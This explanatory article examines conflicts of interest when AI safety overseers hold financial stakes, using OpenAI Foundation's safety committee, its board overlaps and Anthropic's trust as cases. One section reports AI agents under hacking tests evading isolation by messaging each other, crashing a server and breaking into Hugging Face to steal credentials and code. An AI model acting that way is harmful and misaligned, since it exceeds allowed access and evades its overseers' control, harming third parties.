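# Financial stakes of AI safety overseers in the companies they oversee

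## How a financial stake can change a safety decision

A financial stake in a company is anything that makes its holder richer or poorer as the company does better or worse. Overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the people and bodies with a duty to check, approve or stop what a developer does, and some of them have stakes in the companies they oversee. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and also owns about 26% of it. OpenAI has proposed making the US government a shareholder too, according to Euronews' *OpenAI offers the US government a 5% ownership stake* (2026). Outside evaluators who test AI models for dangers may depend on the developers for fees and access. Such arrangements are much older than AI. One American agency used to both collect oil royalties and inspect oil rigs, and stock exchanges have policed the brokers who owned them.

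A committee might have to decide whether to hold a new AI model back for three more months of testing. Suppose the committee belongs to a body that owns shares in the developer, and the delay would lower the share price. The shares may change the decision even if nobody has bribed the members or asked them for a favour, and even if all of them sincerely want the model to be safe. Whether this happens depends on the size of the holding, the cost of the delay, and who would bear the damage from an accident.

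### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

The committee has a conflict of interest. Medical institutions have defined this idea carefully because drug companies pay many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. For the committee, the primary interest is public safety and the secondary interest is the share price. There is usually nothing wrong with the secondary interest itself, but it becomes objectionable when it outweighs the primary one in the decision.

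Under this definition, the conflict exists whether or not the money influences anyone. Saying that the committee has a conflict describes its situation without judging its members' characters. People with conflicts often respond that others should look at their record or at the decision itself. The National Academies reply that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. Both points apply to AI. Few people outside a developer can tell whether a release was prudent, and an accident would reveal a bad decision only after causing harm.

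Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies judge by how likely undue influence is and how serious the harm would be. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large, the relationship is long and close, and the decision-maker has wide discretion. The harm is worse when the decision affects many people and nobody independent reviews it. A large shareholder with the final say on releasing a widely used model would have a severe conflict by nearly all of these criteria. The conflict would be much milder for an evaluator who owns a few shares and plays a minor part in a test that others repeat.

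Regulatory capture is different from a financial stake, though people often confuse the two. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler wrote that firms want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on competing products, and fixed prices. One example of such barriers was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler's article has become the standard reference for capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

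Later writers found capture almost everywhere, often on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter standard. They define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it has to do three things:

- state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence or argument could refute;
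- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

This test requires more than a benefit to the industry, because a regulator may help an industry by mistake, by coincidence, or as a side effect of serving the public.

Now suppose that the committee releases the model and that this was the wrong decision. The allegation of capture fails at the third step because the developer never lobbied anyone, but the overseer still had a conflict of interest. A stake creates an incentive from the day the overseer acquires it, even if the company does nothing afterwards. Rules on lobbying and gifts therefore do not address this incentive. Selling the shares would remove it, and recusal would keep the conflicted person out of the decision.

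A conflict of interest and capture can also occur together. A company might give its regulator shares in the hope of gentler treatment, which would make the conflict of interest the means of capture. Carpenter and Moss's test would still require evidence that the company had this aim and that policy changed as a result.

### Forms of stake, and the power to decide

The simplest form of stake is shares held by an institution. The OpenAI Foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so a one percent fall in their value would cost it $1.4 billion. Board members may gain nothing personally from such a holding, which makes it less troubling in one respect, because the National Academies treat personal income as a greater concern than payments to an institution.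 But the sums are far larger, and board members may feel obliged to protect an endowment that funds charitable work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, acknowledges that many experts in the field hold shares in these companies. It recommends that the lead auditor hold no shares directly in the company being audited, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any they hold. A stricter rule would exclude many of the available experts.

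Royalties and cuts of sales tie an overseer's income to the volume of business rather than to the company's value. For example, a government that takes a share of each barrel of oil loses money every day that a safety order stops the pumps.

Fees are less obviously a stake, because a fixed fee is the same whatever the evaluator finds. But an evaluator may expect a harsh report to end the relationship, and with it future contracts and access to the developer's models, which can matter as much as the money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that evaluators who work inside developers should, at a minimum, avoid significant commercial ties and any payment that depends on the outcome. That rules out a bonus for a favourable verdict, but does not by itself deal with the evaluator's hope of being hired again.

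Owning part of a company can be separated from having power over it. Cash-flow rights are claims on a company's profits or sale value, while control rights are powers to decide, such as appointing directors or blocking a release. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) describes two very large shareholders in OpenAI, Microsoft with 27% and the Foundation with 26%. Only the Foundation appoints the board. The two have almost the same financial reason to dislike a delay, but Microsoft's matters less to a safety decision because Microsoft does not appoint the board. A body can also have control rights without owning shares, so that it can stop a release without losing money. Financial stakes become a problem when the same body holds both cash-flow rights and control over safety.

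### A model of the decision to delay

A little arithmetic shows how large a stake has to be before it changes a decision. Let *s* be the overseer's share of the company and *p* the chance of an accident that the delay would prevent. Let *H* be the harm the accident would do to outsiders, *L* the company's own loss from it, and *C* the cost of the delay to the company. An overseer who counts the harm to outsiders in full, and adds its own share of the company's gains and losses, will delay the release if

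*p*(*H* + *sL*) > *sC*

The left side is the expected damage the delay avoids, as this overseer judges it, and the right side is the overseer's share of the delay's cost.

Investors worry about both *L* and *C*. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, written for prospective shareholders in the developer Anthropic, warns that a safety failure could bring legal liability, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust, all of which belong in *L*. It also tells investors to ask whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases, which is *C*.

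The numbers in this example are invented. An accident has a 1% chance of happening, and it would do $200 billion of harm to outsiders and cost the company $50 billion. Delay costs the company $10 billion, but $9 billion of that is business that goes to rivals, so society as a whole loses only $1 billion. Delay therefore saves society an expected $2.5 billion (1% of $250 billion) at a cost of $1 billion, so society benefits from it. The last column of the table gives the chance of an accident above which each party would choose to delay.

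| Who decides | Expected damage avoided | Cost of delay | Decision | Delays if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $2.5bn | $1bn | Delay | 0.4% |
| Overseer with no stake | $2bn | $0 | Delay | 0% |
| Overseer with 5% | $2.03bn | $0.5bn | Delay | 0.25% |
| Overseer with 26% | $2.13bn | $2.6bn | Release | 1.2% |
| Sole owner | $2.5bn | $10bn | Release | 4% |

The overseer with a 26% stake releases the model even after counting the full dollar value of the harm to the public. With these numbers, an overseer would release it at any stake above about 21%.

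The mistake comes from the $9 billion in sales that would go to rivals. Shareholders lose that money, but society loses nothing if the customers are served just as well elsewhere. If the whole $10 billion had been a loss to society, the overseer with a 26% stake would have been right to release the model. In this analysis, a stake never makes a part-owner less cautious than society should be, as long as the owner counts public harm in full and no business passes to rivals. A stake is therefore most dangerous when developers are racing, because a developer that pauses loses customers to its rivals.

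A stake can also push toward caution. Each extra percentage point of ownership adds to both sides of the inequality, and it adds more to the left whenever the company's own expected loss from the accident, *pL*, exceeds the cost of the delay, *C*. In the example, *pL* is $0.5 billion. If a two-week delay costing $0.3 billion were enough to prevent the accident, even a selfish owner would want the delay, and a larger stake would make them want it more. Ownership should therefore help against failures that directly cost the company money, such as a leak of its customers' data. It should help much less where the victims cannot trace the harm to its source. It also adds little protection against the worst accidents, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so *L* stops growing at that point even if *H* continues to rise.

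An overseer with no stake has the opposite weakness. Delay costs it nothing, so it will delay for any risk. If the chance of an accident falls to one in ten thousand, delay spares society an expected $25 million but costs it $1 billion, so society is better off with release. An overseer with no shares still delays, because it counts $20 million of avoided harm and no cost. An overseer with a 5% stake weighs roughly the same $20 million against a cost of $500 million and correctly releases the model. With these invented figures, an overseer with a stake of about 8% would have the same threshold for delay as society.

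The example should not be used to choose a stake, because the right percentage depends on every number in it, and those numbers change with each release. There are also other ways to counter excess caution. A regulator can have a legal duty to weigh what the public loses by waiting, and users who want the product will usually say so. The model does show that removing the stake does not by itself produce good decisions, because the overseer still needs some reason to care about what is lost by saying no.

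It is generous to assume that the overseer counts public harm in full. An overseer with a 5% stake would also release the model in the original example if they gave a dollar of harm to strangers less than about 24 cents of weight. The assumption is hardly credible for personal shares. Someone who owns a thousandth of one percent of the company loses $100,000 by the delay. That loss is very small compared with $2 billion of expected harm if the two count dollar for dollar. But few people value strangers' losses as much as their own savings, and this owner would choose release if they gave strangers' dollars less than about one twenty-thousandth of the weight of their own. The size of a personal holding relative to the owner's other wealth is a better guide to its influence than the percentage of the company it represents.

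### Bias without intent

The model also assumes that the overseer knows *p* and *H*. In practice, someone has to estimate them from incomplete tests and contested arguments, and a stake may affect the estimate before anyone does the calculation. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how much conflicts of interest have compromised them.

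*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on 112 paid volunteers that shows how this can happen. The volunteers worked in groups of four, as the buyer of a company, its seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller each valued the company, their agents endorsed the figure or suggested another, and the buyer and seller then bargained over the price. Each agent also wrote a private estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. The researchers asked the agents to make this estimate as impartial as they could, and paid $3 extra to any agent who came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation that a panel of eight accounting and finance professors had settled on.

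The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, though both groups had read the same pages and had a financial incentive to be accurate. The agents knew that their roles had affected their estimates, but they underestimated by how much. The sellers' agents thought their role had added $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had taken off $0.13 million. The actual gaps from the panel's figure were at least three times as large for the sellers' agents and about thirty times as large for the buyers' agents. When the researchers let agents bet on their own accuracy, the accurate ones were no more likely than the others to take the bet.

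The result shows that working for one side was enough to bias the agents' estimates, but it does not show that money biased them. The researchers varied the agents' pay: some received a flat $9, some earned more as their side got a better price, and some could hope for future business from the person they advised. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. Agents on the flat fee also leaned toward their side, though they gained nothing by it. With only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money, so it does not rule out that shares and bonuses bias judgment. In a further experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent the flat fee, and the gap between the two sides appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

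Students and other young volunteers in a corporate finance exercise are not much like the members of a safety committee. But the same researchers had also given 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting problems, telling half of them that the company had hired them and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The effect is modest, but it took only a line in the instructions to produce it. The researchers concede that no participant in any of the experiments risked punishment for a dishonest answer, whereas real auditors do. They doubt that the threat of punishment removes the bias, because penalties are remote and uncertain while a client is close at hand, and because people cannot correct a bias whose size they misjudge. They also concede that the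 agents may simply have wanted their private figures to match their public ones. A board member who has praised a product in public would feel the same pressure to be consistent.

For AI overseers, this means that selling their shares may not be enough. A director who owns no stock but has spent two years helping the company succeed is in a similar position to the flat-fee agents, and so is an evaluator who works among the developer's staff. It is still unclear how strongly such ties affect judgments about AI, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators among subjects that still need research.

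Even a small bias in the estimates could matter, because it adds to the effect of the incentive. Suppose the overseer in the invented example owns 15% of the company. If it reads the evidence without bias and puts the chance of an accident at 1%, it expects a delay to prevent $2.08 billion of damage at a cost of $1.5 billion, so it delays. If it reads the same evidence slightly optimistically and puts the chance at 0.6%, it expects a delay to prevent only about $1.25 billion of damage, so it releases the model, sincerely believing that this is the right decision.

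## The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, so it is in much the same position as the overseer in that invented example. Its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the company from releasing a model.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for its research. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the two. The company would run itself, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in health care, education and science. That plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*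 (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and reviewed OpenAI's plans for about a year.

The restructuring that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 kept the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The foundation has both a financial stake in the company and a say over safety, whereas under the 2024 proposal it would have had only the stake. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presented the combination as an advantage, writing in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit would control the company and "share directly in its success".

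### Control, shares and the warrant

The Foundation has three separate holdings in OpenAI.

| Holding | What it gives the Foundation | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Class N shares | Power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and to veto some major changes | Last as long as the Foundation keeps them |
| Ordinary shares | A proportional claim on the company's value | 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130bn |
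| Warrant | A right to more shares | Pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold; runs for 15 years; number of shares undisclosed |

The Foundation's control of the company comes entirely from its Class N shares and does not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

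Other shareholders can resist only by dismissing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote of all shareholders, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group is a coalition of advocates, including a former OpenAI employee, that opposed the restructuring. As long as the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, reaching two thirds would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. The Foundation would choose the replacements for any directors removed.

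The Foundation's ordinary shares have become more valuable since closing, but they probably represent a smaller part of the company. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3% of the company while its value rose to about $190 billion. The Foundation's percentage could shrink again if OpenAI gives the US government the 5% stake it has proposed. OpenAI has not said whether those shares would come from the Foundation.

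The warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price. OpenAI's *Our structure* outlines its terms but omits the number of shares. If the share price has not risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets nothing. Above that point, it receives more shares the higher the price is. The $130 billion value of a 26% stake implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion at closing. A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years, or about 17% a year, would value the company at $5 trillion or more, depending on whether OpenAI issues new shares in the meantime.

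Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public may need caution, and that this might bias the SSC's decisions on releases. The published terms only partly support the objection. The warrant depends on the share price at expiry, so delaying a release by three months in 2026 would matter only if it still affected the price in about 2040.

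The warrant more clearly rewards risk. Suppose OpenAI could choose between a cautious strategy that was certain to multiply the share price by eight and a gamble with an even chance of multiplying it by fourteen or wiping it out. An ordinary shareholder would do better on average with the cautious strategy. But the warrant pays out only if the gamble succeeds. If it then raised the Foundation's stake from 26% to 30%, the gamble would be worth slightly more to the Foundation on average than the cautious strategy, ignoring whatever it paid for the extra shares.

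These holdings are almost everything the Foundation has. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By year's end its holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. It gave away about $41 million that year. It has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, as 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) reported in December. It has promised $25 billion in all for curing diseases and for technical protection against AI's risks.

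To keep such promises, the Foundation will eventually have to sell shares. If the SSC holds back a model and the share price falls, the Foundation has less to give away. With its stake valued at $190 billion, a fall of just over half a percent would cost it as much as the grants it approved in those eight months.

Yet the Foundation has promised far less than its shares are worth. The shares would cover the full $25 billion even if their price fell by 87%, and delaying one model is very unlikely to cause a larger fall. A director who worries only about existing promises therefore has little reason to fear the SSC. The pressure is stronger on a director who hopes the Foundation will eventually spend hundreds of billions, or who feels bound to protect the endowment.

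### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general did not try to shrink the nonprofit's stake, and charity law gave them a reason to want a large one. California's attorney general is responsible for protecting charities' assets, and agreed not to object on the understanding that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Many critics thought the nonprofit had received too little. Its old stake was reportedly only about 2%, but it also had a right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit was giving up most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Giving the nonprofit more shares would have addressed this complaint but worsened the conflict of interest.

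The conditions therefore govern who makes safety decisions and what they may consider, and leave the Foundation's financial stake unchanged. The most important is a rule in the company's certificate of incorporation that requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The rule also covers SSC members. In the model of the decision to delay, this amounts to setting the overseer's share *s* to zero, so the Foundation has to decide as if it owned no stake in the company.

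Directors could still consider money because of the mission itself. The Foundation's shares pay for grants to cure diseases, which benefit humanity, so a director might sincerely see a fall in the share price as damage to the mission. The ban on considering stockholders' interests should exclude this reasoning, since the Foundation is a stockholder, but outsiders can rarely tell what directors had in mind. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require records, made at the time, of how the SSC reached its important decisions.

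The SSC has broad powers on paper. It is a committee of the Foundation, and the memorandum calls for a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get. Within a year, a second director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The company must also give the Foundation any staff and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree about what is reasonable.

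Page Hedley, the former employee in the coalition, called the mission-only rule and the SSC's power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The extent of that power is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority, or explained which decisions it counts as safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain has asked, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

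Some of the other conditions rely heavily on the company's own judgment. Most of its directors must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", but the company's board decides who meets this standard. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each, which the company's chief compliance officer helps teach. The attorneys general provide outside supervision and can go to court over a breach. Senior managers must also be available to meet California's officials every quarter.

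### The committee's record

The clearest evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said it had met no pushback.

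The committee's model delays count against the suspicion that the stake has made it passive. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a large loss for the sake of safety. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost, and a company has little reason to resist an inexpensive delay. It is also unclear when the delays happened. The SSC existed before the restructuring, and a delay from that period would not show how it behaves when the Foundation has its present stake.

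In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. As early as May, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

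A financial stake would encourage decisions like these to carry on, because stopping would have caused delays. But there is no public evidence that money influenced them. Models from Anthropic and Meta, which have different owners, also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Ordinary haste, or a failure to understand the warnings, could explain all three cases.

The break-in exposed a weakness in the safeguards. The SSC's power to stop releases cannot prevent harm by a model that is still in testing. The SSC can also review how OpenAI develops its models, but it can act only on what it knows, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The mission-only rule would not have helped much either, because it applies to directors, and employees seem to have made most of the decisions in June and July. Current and former employees are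 among OpenAI's shareholders, and the conditions do not require them to ignore the share price. OpenAI has since said the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident.

The release of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, tested the committee more directly. In August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy, and paused part of the model's training and testing until it had strengthened its safeguards. It released Astra in early September. The SSC has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), so it must have approved Astra or at least decided not to stop it. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents by then, so outsiders could only guess at the committee's reasons.

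There was also little written policy to judge the decision by. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs when a model is safe to release, did not specify safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had already classed Astra as critical but had not updated the framework. OpenAI had announced safeguards for Astra itself, including isolated test environments and stronger protection against theft of the model, which may well have been adequate. But without a standard set in advance, the SSC had wide discretion, which makes its conflict of interest more serious.

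The SSC also probably cannot investigate much for itself. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

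This matters even if no committee member cares about the share price. Part-time directors who get nearly all their information from the company are likely to see its risks much as the company does. The Foundation could address this, since its own board has the final say on the resources it needs. The committee might also learn from the outside assessors whom OpenAI agreed to host in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

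### The overlapping boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would vote to dismiss a company director are company directors themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and the business moving together. The overlap also gives the directors first-hand knowledge of the company, which is useful when the Foundation has so few staff. Not For Private Gain replied that if these directors become loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them will be effectively meaningless.

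Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This is too strong, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although he soon returned, and Kolter has since testified to the two delays. But neither example shows nine directors with seats on both boards overruling the company on a matter that would cost it a great deal.

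In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which OpenAI features on its website as customers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026.

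These ties create different incentives. A bank would probably lose little if a new model came out three months late, but it could be badly hurt if a faulty one leaked its customers' data. Sierra is more exposed to delay because its products depend on OpenAI's models. A supplier of computing power or energy has a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, and may have little contact with the customers an unsafe model would hurt. Directors could address many of these conflicts by recusing themselves case by case, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell when they do.

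### Paul Christiano's two roles

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, days after Astra's release. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. When he joined, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. A board that wanted a compliant committee would probably not have chosen him. *OpenAI Report Card* suspected the appointment was a publicity move during the uproar over the break-in, but Christiano has a vote on the committee whatever the motive.

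Christiano also kept his job as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models. He could therefore have helped the government judge OpenAI's models while sharing responsibility for them at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that, as a government adviser, Christiano will recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

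Without the second part of that recusal, Christiano could still have taken part in tests of OpenAI's rivals, and a harsh verdict on a rival's model could help OpenAI as much as a mild one on its own. But the recusal also means that the government loses his help with evaluations, which he had worked on there. He still knows the government's methods, and that knowledge would be useful to a company preparing for a test. He also remains free to vote on OpenAI's models as a member of the SSC.

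Christiano's appointment also filled the second seat that the attorneys general had required by late October. Delaware's wording, reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, calls for at least two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. The Foundation now has two. California's memorandum instead requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which was produced by critics, counts the condition as met. The wording still matters in practice, because moving an existing director off the company's board would have cut the overlap from nine people to eight, whereas adding a newcomer left it at nine.

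### Whether the mission and the business advance together

OpenAI argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the structure lets the Foundation do more good as the company succeeds, because the nonprofit's shares rise in value and it can spend more on philanthropy. The restructuring also made it easier for the company to raise money and attract staff, and a developer that could do neither would have little influence over how AGI turns out.

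The sums involved make this a serious argument, because a charity with nearly $200 billion can pay for far more medical research than one with $14 million. The stake may also keep the Foundation from being too cautious, as an overseer that loses nothing by delay might be, and it gives the Foundation a financial reason to avoid accidents that would hurt the company.

Critics reply that safety and profit can conflict, and OpenAI's own Charter, a statement of its principles, describes such a case. OpenAI promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Keeping this promise could cost shareholders, including the Foundation, an enormous amount. The attorneys general required the company to publish the Charter as the principles by which it will carry out its mission. But the promise is not in the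 company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain doubts that it is legally binding without that. The mission-only rule also supports the critics, because directors would not need it if safety and profit never conflicted.

The grants themselves can create a conflict. Some of the $25 billion is for making AI safer, and good safety research might reveal dangers in OpenAI's own models. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation may be reluctant to fund such research and may prefer projects that help the company, such as training workers to use ChatGPT. If that happened, a larger endowment would not make up for weaker oversight, even judged by OpenAI's stated purpose for the money.

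### The first annual report and the planned listing

The attorneys general's conditions also require the company to publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. The first was due in late October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it by early September. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the SSC has intervened, what staff and money it has, and how it learned of the incidents that led up to the break-in. The condition does not require any of this, so a report about useful products and generous grants might satisfy it without revealing anything about the committee.

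OpenAI also filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not decided on the timing. In August, however, its chief financial officer told employees that it would be public in 2027 or sooner. Once the shares trade daily, directors will be able to see within hours how much investors think a delay has cost. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing.

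A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell its ordinary shares. After a sale, the Foundation would still appoint the company's directors, because that power belongs to the Class N shares, and the SSC would still be its committee. If the Foundation put the proceeds into other investments, its grants would depend much less on OpenAI, and the SSC could delay a model at little cost to the Foundation.

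If the Foundation sold its shares, it would give up later gains on them, which are central to Taylor's case, and trying to sell nearly $200 billion of stock quickly would probably lower the price. Other shareholders could also dismiss directors more easily, since they would need only two thirds of their own votes instead of about 90%. The Foundation could reduce the first two problems by selling slowly and keeping some shares. It would still have the warrant, unless the undisclosed terms allow it to sell that too. California's memorandum neither requires nor forbids the Foundation to sell its ordinary shares.

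## Overseers who own no shares

A company can choose overseers who have never owned its shares, instead of asking overseers to sell theirs. Two AI developers have tried versions of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created a trust in 2023 whose members own no Anthropic stock and now choose most of the company's directors. At OpenAI, most directors on the nonprofit board owned no equity in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

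### The Trust's single share

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a PBC. But only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a PBC's directors, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this pushes directors to put stockholders' finances first, even though the law permits other priorities. So in 2023 Anthropic issued a special class of stock, Class T, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees. Class T gives the Trust no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors.

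The Trust's power to choose directors grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a plan for the Trust to choose one of five directors at first and three of five later. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its filing for the listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), set out five classes of stock.

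| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the seven co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the Trust does not choose | No |
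| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Unlike OpenAI's SSC, the trustees cannot halt a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, choose directors who would halt a release, and replace directors who disappoint them.

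The Trust also has a right to advance notice of some major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, says the Trust can block important decisions. But Anthropic promised only notice in its 2023 description, so the trustees would probably have to block decisions through the directors they appoint.

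### What the trustees may own

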